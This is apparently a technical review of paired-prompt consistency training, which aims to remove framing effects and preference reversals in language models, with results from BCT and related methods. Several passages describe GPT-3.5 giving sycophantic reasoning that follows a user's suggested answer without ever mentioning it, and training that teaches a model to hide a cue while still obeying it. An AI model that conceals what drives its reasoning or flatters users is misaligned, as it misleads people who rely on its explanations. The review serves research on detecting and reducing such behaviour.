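# Training language models on paired prompts to stop preference reversals

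## Preference reversals and why training on single prompts can leave them in place

A preference reversal occurs when a chooser picks differently among the same options only because someone has reworded the choice, reordered the options or added an irrelevant cue. The standard example is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students in California and British Columbia were asked to imagine an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people and to pick one of two programs against it. In one group of 152, 72 percent picked Program A, which would save 200 people, over Program B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In a second group of 155, only 22 percent picked Program C, under which 400 people would die, over Program D, under which there was a one-in-three chance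 that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. A and C are the same program, and so are B and D.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the shift by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favors the sure program. Losing 400 for certain feels more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, which favors the gamble.

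Many language models also reverse in the same direction when they answer such questions. One remedy is paired-prompt consistency training, which puts both versions of a choice into the training data and penalizes the difference between the model's answers. The main open question is whether this gives a model steadier preferences or only makes it insensitive to the variations in its training set.

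A frame is one of several ways of describing the same choice, such as by lives saved or by lives lost. Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the chooser's own conception of the acts and outcomes, which is harder to observe and depends only partly on the wording. Research on language models mostly uses "frame" to mean the wording, since that is what an experimenter can vary.

It is not always obvious whether two wordings describe the same choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman proposed treating them as the same problem if the chooser, on reflection, would see them that way. They called the requirement that such wordings lead to the same choice "invariance", and thought it harder to reject than transitivity (the rule that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z).

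Coherence is a stronger property than invariance. A coherent chooser's decisions all fit one stable set of preferences, across contexts and different choices. In another problem from the 1981 paper, 150 students faced two decisions at once. In the first, 84 percent took a sure gain of 240 dollars over a 25 percent chance of winning 1,000. In the second, 87 percent took a 75 percent chance of losing 1,000 dollars over a sure loss of 750. Together, the two popular picks amount to a 25 percent chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75 percent chance of losing 760. The two unpopular picks amount to a 25 percent chance of winning 250 dollars and a 75 percent chance of losing 750, which is a larger gain and a smaller loss. Someone could make the popular picks under every paraphrase of each decision, without ever reversing, and still end up with the worse combination.

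"Preference reversal" has an older, narrower sense, from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). Subjects chose between pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest win and the other with a poor chance of a large win. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 subjects, 127 put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the other bet. The question changed from choosing to pricing, while the description of the bets stayed the same. Work on language models mostly uses the broader sense, in which the same question is presented differently.

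In the disease problem experiment, each student saw only one version, so the results show a shift between groups but not which students would have switched. A model can answer both versions in separate conversations, with no memory of one while answering the other, so an experimenter can observe the reversal in an individual model and train against it.

### What a loss over single prompts does to a reversal

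A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The model's policy is this mapping from prompts to response probabilities. Training changes the policy by adjusting the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to lower a training loss. The loss is a number that is high when the model behaves badly on the training examples.

In supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies a target response, or label, for each prompt, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Both methods usually work on a sum with one term per prompt:

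$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \ell\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $x_i$ is a prompt, and $y_i$ is its label (or, in reinforcement learning, the scoring rule for that prompt). No term in the loss compares the model's behavior on one prompt with its behavior on another, so the loss's effect on a reversal depends on the training data. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the model picks the sure program in the disease problem under the gain wording (lives saved), and $p_L$ be that probability under the loss wording (lives lost). A model free of reversals has $p_G = p_L$.

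Suppose first that the labels differ by frame, as they would if they came from the students of 1981. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the label frequencies, so the best policy has $p_G = 0.72$ and $p_L = 0.22$. With equal weight on the two frames, its loss is about 1.12. The best policy that treats both frames alike has a probability of 0.47 in each and a higher loss, about 1.38, so training on these labels rewards the reversal.

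Reinforcement learning can make preference reversals worse. If the reward for an answer is the share of people who favor it, the expected reward is highest when the model always picks the sure program under the gain wording and never picks it under the loss wording. A 50-point gap between the two wordings among raters then becomes a 100-point gap in the model, unless another part of the objective limits it. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier findings that models fine-tuned to follow instructions are sometimes more sensitive to gain and loss frames. That fits this mechanism, though other differences in training could produce the same pattern.

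If both frames appear in the training data with the same label, the loss penalizes reversals on those items. When that label is the sure program, the loss is lowest at $p_G = p_L = 1$, where the model cannot reverse. But the loss scores each frame separately, so short of that minimum it can be lower for an inconsistent model than for a consistent one. A policy with $p_G = 0.99$ and $p_L = 0.50$ has a loss of about 0.70, while one with 0.70 in both frames has a loss of about 0.71. This approach also needs a defensible label. That is easy to find for a factual question, but in the disease problem the two programs save the same number of lives on average, so neither answer is correct. Invariance requires only that the model give the same answer in both frames.

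In the remaining case, only one frame of a question appears in the training data. This is probably the most common case in practice, since people who build datasets seldom have a reason to write the same question twice. The loss then depends on $p_G$ but not on $p_L$, so every value of $p_L$ from 0 to 1 gives the same loss. Training will still change the model's answer to the missing frame, because the same parameters produce both answers, but whether that answer moves toward agreement depends on how the training generalizes. A paired loss fixes this by adding a term that grows as the model's behavior on the two versions diverges, and that term needs no label for either version.

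Ordinary training may sometimes remove reversals. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles and found two clusters. Conversational models were highly sensitive to gain-loss wording and to the order of the options. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were nearly insensitive to both and mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff. Among open models, the split followed training for mathematical reasoning. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell in the first cluster and its mathematical version in the second. The study compared released models, which may differ in other ways, and used three basic pairs of gambles. Still, the results suggest that learning to calculate an answer can remove a reversal that training did not target, at least when the answer can be calculated.

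### How large framing effects are in language models

The closest recent analogue of the disease problem is in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026). They wrote four scenarios with 600 units at risk (an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire), each in a gain and a loss version, and had six models answer without a reasoning step. Every model picked the safe option less often under the loss wording, by between 27 and 79 percentage points. GPT-4.1 picked it 100 percent of the time under gain wording and 38 percent under loss wording. The gap also varied across paraphrases that kept the frame and the numbers, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model.

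The disease problem is so famous that its text and expected result are probably in the training data, which is a weakness in a test item for models. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) compared the textbook problem with a structurally matched one about invented logistics failures, and ran both with and without a line in the prompt that named the experiment. In gpt-oss-120B, the only model Bose tested for framing, the effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and it was larger on the invented scenario. A model may thus be producing the behavior it associates with a famous study, and reciting the textbook item cannot fully explain the effect. Since the model showed no framing effect without that line, the gaps that Chandramouli and Gernand reported do not carry over to every model.

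Asking a model for advice is closer to everyday use than forcing it to choose between programs. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and law and consumer rights. Each asks whether someone should take a consequential step, such as a treatment or an investment, with a 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent chance of a good outcome. The gain wording states that chance, and the loss wording states the chance that the good outcome will not happen. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain. Their answers differed between the two wordings in 32.41 percent of 6,644 complete sets of prompts. The rate for individual models ranged from 21.58 percent (Qwen3-VL-235B) to 63.33 percent (GPT-4o-mini).

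These scenarios came from fixed templates, so their stilted wording could have caused the effect. To test this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and ran three of the models on both versions, three times each. The answer changed with the frame in 36.81 percent of comparisons with the templates and 34.20 percent with the conversational wording. Chance variation explains little of this, since repeated runs of the same conversational prompt with the same frame gave different answers only 7.12 percent of the time. When the prompt stated both complementary probabilities, changes between frames fell to 6.68 percent.

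The number of these changes that count as preference reversals depends on whether "uncertain" is an option. In the seven-model test, answers flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 percent of the sets. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. For someone deciding on a treatment, that is a real difference in advice, but a milder one than the swing in the disease problem.

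The study also suggests that the good results for reasoning models do not extend to every kind of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro is in Ge and colleagues' insensitive cluster, but its advice changed category in 32.56 percent of sets in the seven-model test. A likely reason is that a model can compute a gamble's expected payoff, but has no payoff to compute when asked whether a 40 percent chance of success justifies a career move, so it must choose its own threshold.

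The largest shift comes from a voting problem. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families two prompts, 20 times each, with no communication between the models. In both prompts, everyone votes for A or B. A-voters always survive, and B-voters die if too few others choose B. The first prompt opens with the voter's own outcome, stating that you will survive if you choose A. The second describes outcomes for the group, stating that B-voters die if more than half choose A and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials under the first prompt and 68.8 percent under the second. Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models moved only from 25 to 35 percent. In an exploratory analysis, the share choosing B rose from 5.4 to 81.1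 percent among responses without visible reasoning, and from 0.3 to 25.4 percent among those with it.

That figure needs more caution than the others because it rests on one pair of prompts, and the two do not match exactly. The second prompt omits the statement that every living human must vote, does not cover an exact tie, and leaves the reader to infer that A-voters are safe. A more serious problem is that how good a choice B is depends on how others will vote. A voter who expects the others to read the same text and respond to its cooperative tone has some reason to respond to it too. It is therefore debatable whether the two prompts pose the same problem under the reflective test of 1986, and so whether a change of vote between them is a mistake.

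Factual questions avoid that dispute because they have a right answer. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) introduces FramingQA, a benchmark built from 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and simulated robotics, with each case turned into many questions about the same facts. Some questions name the correct answer ("Is this a courts question?") and others name a wrong one. Some add a premise that favors one answer, and the yes-no questions come in both plain and negated forms. Nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, answered the text questions without reasoning first.

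On multiple-choice items where only the question's phrasing favored one answer, Mistral 7B was right 87.9 percent of the time when the question named the correct answer and 27.5 percent when it named a wrong one. Llama 3.1 70B scored 67.3 and 61.0 percent, so the size of the effect varies greatly between models. Kim and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every version of a case correctly. Models did so in 1.4 to 35.2 percent of multiple-choice cases, although their average accuracy on single questions was 48 to 60 percent. They never did so on yes-no questions, although their average accuracy there was between 52 and 61 percent.

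The zero partly reflects how strict the test is, since a yes-no case has about 63 versions and one wrong answer fails it. The average is also less impressive than it looks. Half of the yes-no questions have "yes" as the right answer, so a model that always said yes would score 50 percent, and some of the models lean toward yes. Mistral 7B answered all of a case's "yes" questions correctly in 30.8 percent of cases, but it never answered all of a case's "no" questions correctly. Its average accuracy of 57.4 percent doesn't show this pattern, which appears only when answers are compared across versions of the same case.

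## What a paired loss measures and which models satisfy it

Most paired losses fit a single formula. In slightly different symbols, it appears in this form in the work of Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t_1,t_2}\Big[d\big(f_\theta(x,t_1),\, f_\theta(x,t_2)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the underlying choice, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are two ways of presenting it, such as two frames, or a neutral prompt (the bare question) and a cued prompt (the same question with an irrelevant cue added). The function $f_\theta$ gives the part of the model's behavior being compared, $d$ is a distance between the two results, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the questions and versions in the training data. In the disease problem, $f_\theta$ could be the probability of picking the sure program, and $d$ the squared difference between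 the two probabilities.

Since the formula contains no correct answer, a low loss shows only that the two sides match.

### What to compare and which side moves

The narrowest paired loss compares the probability of one answer across the two prompts. A broader one compares the model's probabilities for every next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout a response. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose sampling a full response to each version of the prompt and scoring the pair with a function that returns, for example, 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they are not. Another language model can judge whether they are consistent.

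Training can also match the model's internal states. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) use cross-entropy for output tokens, squared error for the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and updates), cosine distance for the states inside each layer's feed-forward block, and Jensen–Shannon divergence for attention weights.

Comparing more of the response constrains more of the model's behavior. If only the final choice has to match, the model can explain its choice differently under each version of the prompt, whereas matching whole responses also requires similar wording. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, object to matching whole responses when one version contains a cue, because the model may learn to stop mentioning the cue while still following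 it.

The choice of distance determines which mismatches the loss penalizes most. Suppose a model picks the safe option with probability 0.8 in the gain frame and 0.3 in the loss frame, and on another question with probabilities 0.999 and 0.99. The squared differences are 0.25 and about 0.0001, so the first question accounts for almost all of the loss. But some methods compare logits, which for a two-way choice are the logarithms of the odds. On that scale the gaps are 2.2 and 2.3, so the loss penalizes the second question slightly more, although the model picks the safe option there almost every time in both frames. The common divergences between probability distributions behave more like the squared difference in this case. They include the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution predicts samples from another, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which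 measures how far two distributions lie from their average.

A loss can also keep one side of the pair fixed. In activation consistency training (ACT), the target is the original model's internal activations on the neutral prompt, and training changes only how the model processes the cued prompt. Gautam and colleagues get a fixed target with little overhead by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and switching it off whenever they need the original model. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model, given the neutral prompt, to score each token of the responses that the model being trained gives to the cued prompt.

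Other methods adjust the model's outputs on both prompts. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) describes one of these, PPCL, which combines ordinary cross-entropy on both phrasings of a question with a Jensen–Shannon term between the two outputs. A compromise is to compute the target from the current model at every step but block the gradient (the signal that sets how each parameter changes) from passing through it. Training then never adjusts the target directly, though the target still changes as the model does.

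A fixed target works well when the prompts differ by a cue, since the prompt without the cue is the natural reference. With gain and loss frames, using one frame as the fixed target means deciding in advance which has the better answer. Imran and colleagues' method can use either one prompt as the reference or the whole set, in which case training pulls every version toward the average.

### When only the target is paired

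Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes a model to give, on the cued prompt, the response it gave to the neutral prompt. As Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe it, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The original model supplies a response $y$ to the neutral prompt, and training then minimizes

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{cued}})$$

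This loss is computed on single prompts, and the pairing affects only the choice of $y$. Averaged over many sampled responses, the loss equals the cross-entropy between the original model's distribution of responses to the neutral prompt and the current model's distribution of responses to the cued prompt. To that extent, BCT fits the general formula, with the original model's distribution frozen.

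In practice, a loss that uses sampled responses as labels can behave differently from one that compares two outputs. A single sampled response is a poor estimate of a probability. If the original model picks the safe option with probability 0.8 on each of five similar questions, the labels will on average be four "safe" and one "risky", and a model that memorizes them becomes certain on every question instead of staying at 0.8. The loss also does not depend on the current model's answer to the neutral prompt. If fine-tuning shifts that answer too, the answers to the two prompts can differ again while the loss stays low.

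Studies use the name BCT for different kinds of loss. Africa and Mani's version runs the current model on both prompts at every step and computes the cross-entropy between the two sets of token probabilities, with the gradient blocked on the neutral side. The loss therefore compares two outputs directly, and its target changes as the model trains.

Irpan and colleagues also test direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a dispreferred response. They regard it as a variant of BCT. They take the preferred response from the neutral prompt and the dispreferred one from the cued prompt. The loss uses both responses only as fixed text that the model scores on the cued prompt.

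### Frame effect and noise

Language models usually sample their answers, so two answers can differ even when the frame has no influence. Take again the model that picks the safe option with probability $p = 0.8$ in the gain frame and $q = 0.3$ in the loss frame, and ask it once in each. It answers "safe" then "risky" with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and "risky" then "safe" with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The two answers therefore disagree 62 percent of the time. In general,

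$$p + q - 2pq = \underbrace{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{frame effect}}$$

For this model the noise is 0.37 and the frame effect is 0.25. The noise term has a simple meaning. Two answers to the gain version alone would disagree 32 percent of the time, and two answers to the loss version 42 percent, and 0.37 is the average of these. Training can remove the frame effect and still leave most of the disagreement:

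| Probability of the safe option (gain frame, loss frame) | Noise | Frame effect | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.3 (before training) | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| 0.8, 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving both probabilities to 0.55 removes the frame effect, but disagreement falls by only a fifth because the model now chooses almost at random in both frames. Moving both to 0.8 also removes the frame effect, and disagreement falls further, to 0.32, only because the model's choices are less random. Someone who compared the two training runs by disagreement alone would wrongly conclude that the second had reduced the frame effect more.

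Some published measures mix the frame effect with sampling noise. Han and colleagues report an "invariance rate", the chance that an answer sampled on the cued prompt equals one sampled on the neutral prompt. A model that picks the same one of two options with probability 0.55 on both prompts would score 50.5 percent, despite having no frame effect. Imran and colleagues' total switch rate also includes noise, because it compares one sampled answer per version.

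Subtracting switches in one direction from switches in the other cancels the noise. In the example, 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.50, which is exactly $p - q$. The biased reasoning rate (BRR) is a difference of this kind. It measures how much more often a model picks a given wrong answer when a cue points to it. But opposite shifts on different questions can cancel too. Imran and colleagues give the case of a model that switches toward the suggested answer on half the questions and away from it on the other half, so its average rate stays the same even though the cue has changed every answer.

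Sampling each question repeatedly avoids both problems. With $n$ answers per frame, the squared gap between the two observed rates is on average $(p-q)^2$ plus the noise divided by $n$. In the example, this average is 0.62 with one answer per frame, 0.27 with 20, and 0.253 with 128, the number Imran and colleagues sample per prompt in training. A rougher check is to ask the same version twice and subtract the rate at which those two answers disagree from the rate of disagreement between frames. By this check, the frame accounts for roughly 27 of the 34 percentage points of disagreement on Zhang and colleagues' conversational advice questions.

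Noise also affects what a loss trains a model to do. A loss on the difference between probabilities is zero whenever $p = q$. A loss on disagreement between independently sampled answers, the simplest case of Pres and colleagues' objective, is zero only if the model always gives the same answer. If $p$ and $q$ start at 0.8 and 0.3 and both can change, gradient descent on the disagreement loss moves both to 1, because their average (0.55) slightly favors the safe option. Training thus makes a nearly undecided model certain. This may be welcome on a factual question if the answer is right, but on a question of preference it gives the model a strong preference it did not have before.

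### Constant answers and how to prevent them

A model that always picks the safe option, even if it ignores the question, has neither noise nor a frame effect. It therefore satisfies every version of the loss that penalizes different answers to the two prompts in a pair. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a model that replied "uncertain" to everything would never have changed its advice. Pres and colleagues warn that a model may avoid contradiction in this way, by becoming overly cautious.

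In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tried to make MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, give the same yes-or-no answer to paraphrases of a question about a chest X-ray. When they trained it only to reduce the KL divergence between its answers to the two phrasings, averaged over both directions, it learned to say "Yes" to every question within the first pass through the data, and its accuracy fell to chance.

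They then added an equally weighted term that rewards the correct answer on both phrasings, and trained on 500 pairs. On 158 test questions, the share of answers that flipped between phrasings fell from 14.6 to 4.4 percent, while accuracy fell from 84.2 to 82.3 percent, a difference of three questions. In preliminary runs, putting more weight on accuracy reduced the gain in consistency, and putting less weight on it risked a partial return of the constant answer.

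Adding pairs that call for different answers can rule out some models that respond the same way to every prompt. Pres and colleagues' framework covers such pairs, including contradictory statements, which the model should not both call true. A model that always says "yes" fails on a question and its negation. But if the loss compares probabilities, a model that says "yes" half the time to everything still passes, because it says "yes" to the question as often as it says "no" to the negation. Comparing sampled answers would catch this model, because half the time it would give the same answer to both.

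A more general remedy is to train toward a fixed target, the original model's answers on the neutral prompt. If the original model picks the safe option with probability 0.8 on one question and 0.1 on another, a model that answers every question the same way cannot match both. However, training then also preserves any mistakes the original model makes on the neutral prompt. A target that comes from the current model protects less well, because it can drift toward a constant as the model does. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward meant to keep the reference rates from drifting this way, but they did not use it in their reported experiments.

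A task loss, such as Sadanandan and Behzadan's accuracy term, penalizes useless answers. It needs labels, which a question like the disease problem lacks, but the labels can come from questions outside the pairs. Pres and colleagues suggest training for consistency alongside the usual objectives that reward helpful and specific responses. This would discourage a model from answering "uncertain" to questions in general, but might not stop it from always making the same choice on the paired questions.

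The third remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model, usually a KL divergence between the new and the original response probabilities. In the running example, suppose training forces the two probabilities to be equal and the penalty determines their common value. If the penalty measures the divergence of the new model from the original, it is smallest at a common probability of about 0.57, where it totals 0.29 over the two frames. Always picking the safe option would give a total penalty of 1.43. The penalty therefore discourages a constant answer but doesn't exclude it, because a strong enough reward for something else could outweigh it.

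These remedies lead to different preferences. A fixed target gives 0.8 or 0.3, depending on which frame supplies it. The penalty gives 0.57, and a task loss moves the preference toward its labels. All of these satisfy the paired loss equally well, so when a choice has no correct answer, the model's final preference depends partly on the training setup.

### Earlier consistency losses and the first held-out test

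Researchers first used consistency losses mainly to train models with fewer labels. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019), which Irpan and colleagues count among the forerunners of their own work, trains a classifier on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Each unlabeled text is paired with an altered copy, made for instance by translating the text into French and back. The loss is the usual cross-entropy on labeled examples plus a cross-entropy between the predictions for each unlabeled text and its copy. The gradient is blocked through the prediction for the original text. With 20 labeled film reviews, the method reached an error rate of 4.2 percent, lower than the best earlier model trained on 25,000.

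Xie and colleagues use agreement to improve accuracy, and their method assumes that altering the input does not change the correct label. In some experiments they also sharpen the target, which would turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.97 at the setting they use for images. Sharpening makes sense when one label is correct, but applied to preferences it would strengthen them for no reason.

Their theoretical analysis treats every example as a point, linked to each example that the alterations could turn it into. Under their assumptions, a label spreads along these links to every connected point and no further. By this reasoning, training on paraphrases would not carry over from a gain-framed question to a loss-framed one if no chain of paraphrases connects them. A pretrained language model may generalize in ways that the analysis leaves out, but experiments would have to test this.

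An early experiment of this sort came from Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. They studied a classifier of toxic comments that gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 percent chance. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, swaps one identity term for another and penalizes the change in the classifier's logit:

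$$\sum_{x} J\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\big|g(x) - g(x')\big|$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary loss on the label $y$, $x'$ is the comment with its identity terms swapped, $g$ is the logit, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the paired part of the loss. Garg and colleagues trained on swaps among 35 identity terms and held out others. On non-toxic comments, the average gap in predicted toxicity between swapped versions fell by about 99 percent for the trained terms, from 0.140 to 0.002, with $\lambda = 5$. For the held-out terms it fell by only about 16 percent, from 0.091 to 0.076.

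The experiment also compared the paired loss with adding the swapped comments to the training data under the same labels as the originals. Adding the comments reduced the gap on trained terms only to 0.127, while the paired loss reduced it much further. Overall accuracy in telling toxic from non-toxic comments hardly differed between the methods.

The effect may have stayed mostly with the trained terms because the classifier had largely learned to treat them as the same word. The average cosine similarity between the vectors for different identity terms rose from 0.25 before paired training to 0.87 afterwards. This is close to memorized invariance, in which a model becomes insensitive to the variations seen in training but not to others. The classifiers were convolutional networks much simpler than today's language models, which already represent many relations between such words and so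 have more to generalize from.

The problem persists in newer models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) tests PPCL, the loss covered in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, on Llama and Qwen models. On the Llama models, PPCL gave the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence between differently worded prompts on the validation set, but not on the test set. On the Qwen models, it did not give the lowest divergence even on the validation set. PPCL penalizes this same divergence in training, so a mismatch between the loss and the measure cannot explain the result.

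## Training a model to repeat its answer to the neutral prompt

Garg and colleagues' paired loss did little for identity terms outside its training set. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, ran a broader test of generalization on a chat model. They used bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) to make GPT-3.5 disregard one cue, a user's suggestion of an answer, and then measured how much eight other cues still influenced it. The version of GPT-3.5 they used, from June 2023, is now old, and later tests of BCT on other models have had mixed results.

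Chua and colleagues wanted to fix the model's explanations as well as its answers. When a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 often argues for whichever answer the user has suggested, without mentioning the suggestion. A reader of that argument would expect the model to give the same answer without the suggestion, and would often be wrong. The researchers read 1,040 responses that had followed a cue. For seven of the nine kinds of cue, no response mentioned it, and for the other two at most 14 percent did.

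### How the training works

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to answer the cued prompt with the response it gave to the neutral prompt. In Chua and colleagues' version, the cue points to a randomly picked answer option, and the repeated response can include step-by-step reasoning.

One of their examples is a puzzle about dates with six answer options. GPT-3.5 responded to the neutral prompt with reasoning that led to option D. The researchers then added the line "If you ask me, my answer would be E" to the prompt and kept the original response as the label. That response doesn't refer to the suggestion because the neutral prompt didn't contain it.

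The training set had 10,000 such pairs, with questions from three collections of reasoning and school science problems (BIG-Bench Hard, OpenBookQA and ARC). Half of the responses contained reasoning and half gave only an answer. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of the suggestion. The researchers added a negated form ("I don't think the answer is...") and varied where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. They also mixed in 10,000 of the model's own responses to ordinary requests to preserve its ability to follow instructions. They ran the fine-tuning eight times and averaged the results.

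Fine-tuning a model on its own responses can change its behavior even without cues. Chua and colleagues therefore trained a control model on the same amount of data, but with neutral prompts in place of the cued ones. The difference between this self-training control and the BCT model shows the effect of including the cues in training.

### Why the labels can be wrong and the cues must be random

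The label in BCT is the original model's answer, whether right or wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 answered 59 to 91 percent of the training questions correctly, depending on the dataset, so many of the labels were wrong. Training on a wrong label still teaches the model to ignore the cue, because the model learns to repeat its original answer when the cue is present. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier remedy that used training data built from public language tasks with correct labels. BCT can use questions without correct labels, including questions of preference, as long as a version without the cue exists. However, Africa and Mani found that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models that already have it.

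The researchers picked the cued option at random, so it was sometimes correct. Always choosing a wrong option would have put an unwanted pattern into the training data. If the questions have four options and the original model is right 80 percent of the time, a cue that always names a wrong option would match the label in only about 7 percent of the examples (the 20 percent of labels that are wrong, divided among three wrong options). The model could then greatly reduce its loss by learning to reject whatever the user suggests. A random cue matches the label 25 percent of the time, so neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the user helps predict the label. Ignoring the cue is the ideal solution in both cases, because the original model answered without seeing it, but training can settle on a cruder rule that fits the data nearly as well.

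The point matters even more in reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* that if a cue predicts the correct answer even weakly, the best policy may be to use it. They train on questions with two options and make the cue right half the time, so it carries no information. Unlike BCT, their method needs correct labels to compute the reward.

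However, training with random cues does not teach a model to take good advice. If the user's suggestion is right and the original answer was wrong, BCT trains the model to repeat the wrong answer. This happened often in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which applied BCT to two small open models. Of the 1,213 training cues, 239 named the correct answer, and the training label contradicted 144 of these for Gemma-2-2B and 114 for Llama-3.1-8B. After training, Gemma was less responsive to both correct and wrong suggestions, and the drop was about a quarter larger for the correct ones.

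### The biased reasoning rate

Chua and colleagues' main measure is the biased reasoning rate (BRR), which for a wrong answer $w$ is

$$\text{BRR} = \Pr(\text{picks } w \mid \text{cue toward } w) - \Pr(\text{picks } w \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

Subtracting the rate on neutral prompts removes cases where the model would have made the same mistake without the suggestion. GPT-3.5 picked a particular wrong answer on 12.5 percent of neutral prompts and on 35.5 percent of prompts in which the user suggested it, so its BRR for suggestions was 23 percentage points. After BCT, it picked that answer on 15.6 percent of prompts with the suggestion, so its BRR was 3 points, still measured against the original model's baseline of 12.5 percent. The BRR ratio is the BRR after training divided by the BRR before, which here is 0.14.

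Most of the test questions came from four datasets not used in training, with 150 questions from each. Tests of a held-out cue therefore involve both new questions and a new cue. The table gives the BRR in percentage points for all nine cues.

| Cue | Original GPT-3.5 | Self-training control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
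| A wrong answer appears as the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| The worked examples include the same question with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| A black square marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| In the examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose | 34 | 33 | 25 |
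| The prompt contains an irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| The two options swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The rows for "Are you sure?" and option order instead show how often the model changes its answer, on the assumption that an unbiased model never would.

BCT removed most of the influence of the trained cue, and the model seems to have learned to ignore suggestions rather than oppose them. The suggested answer in the tests is always wrong, so a model that ruled it out would pick it less than 12.5 percent of the time and be more accurate with the cue than without it. The BCT model picked it slightly more than 12.5 percent of the time, and its accuracy was 59.0 percent with the cue and 59.4 percent without. The original model's accuracy fell from 61.7 to 48.0 percent when the user suggested an answer.

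BCT lowered the average BRR on the held-out cues by 16 points, from 43 to 27. The control, which had no cues in its training data, lowered it to 38, so fine-tuning on the model's own responses probably accounts for about 5 of the 16 points and the cues for the other 11. BCT lowered the BRR more than the control did on every held-out cue except option order.

The BRR ratio for individual held-out cues ranges from 0.29 to 0.95, and similarity to the trained cue does not predict it well. An earlier reply that names a wrong answer resembles a user's suggestion, yet the BRR for that cue fell only from 33 to 25. "Are you sure?" is less similar, since it names no option and pushes the model to abandon its answer, but its BRR fell from 50 to 17. Black squares contain no claim, yet they lost more than half of their influence. If the model had only learned to ignore phrases such as "I think the answer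 is", the squares should have kept about as much influence as in the control, where their BRR was 34, compared with 21 after this training.

### Effects on the reasoning itself

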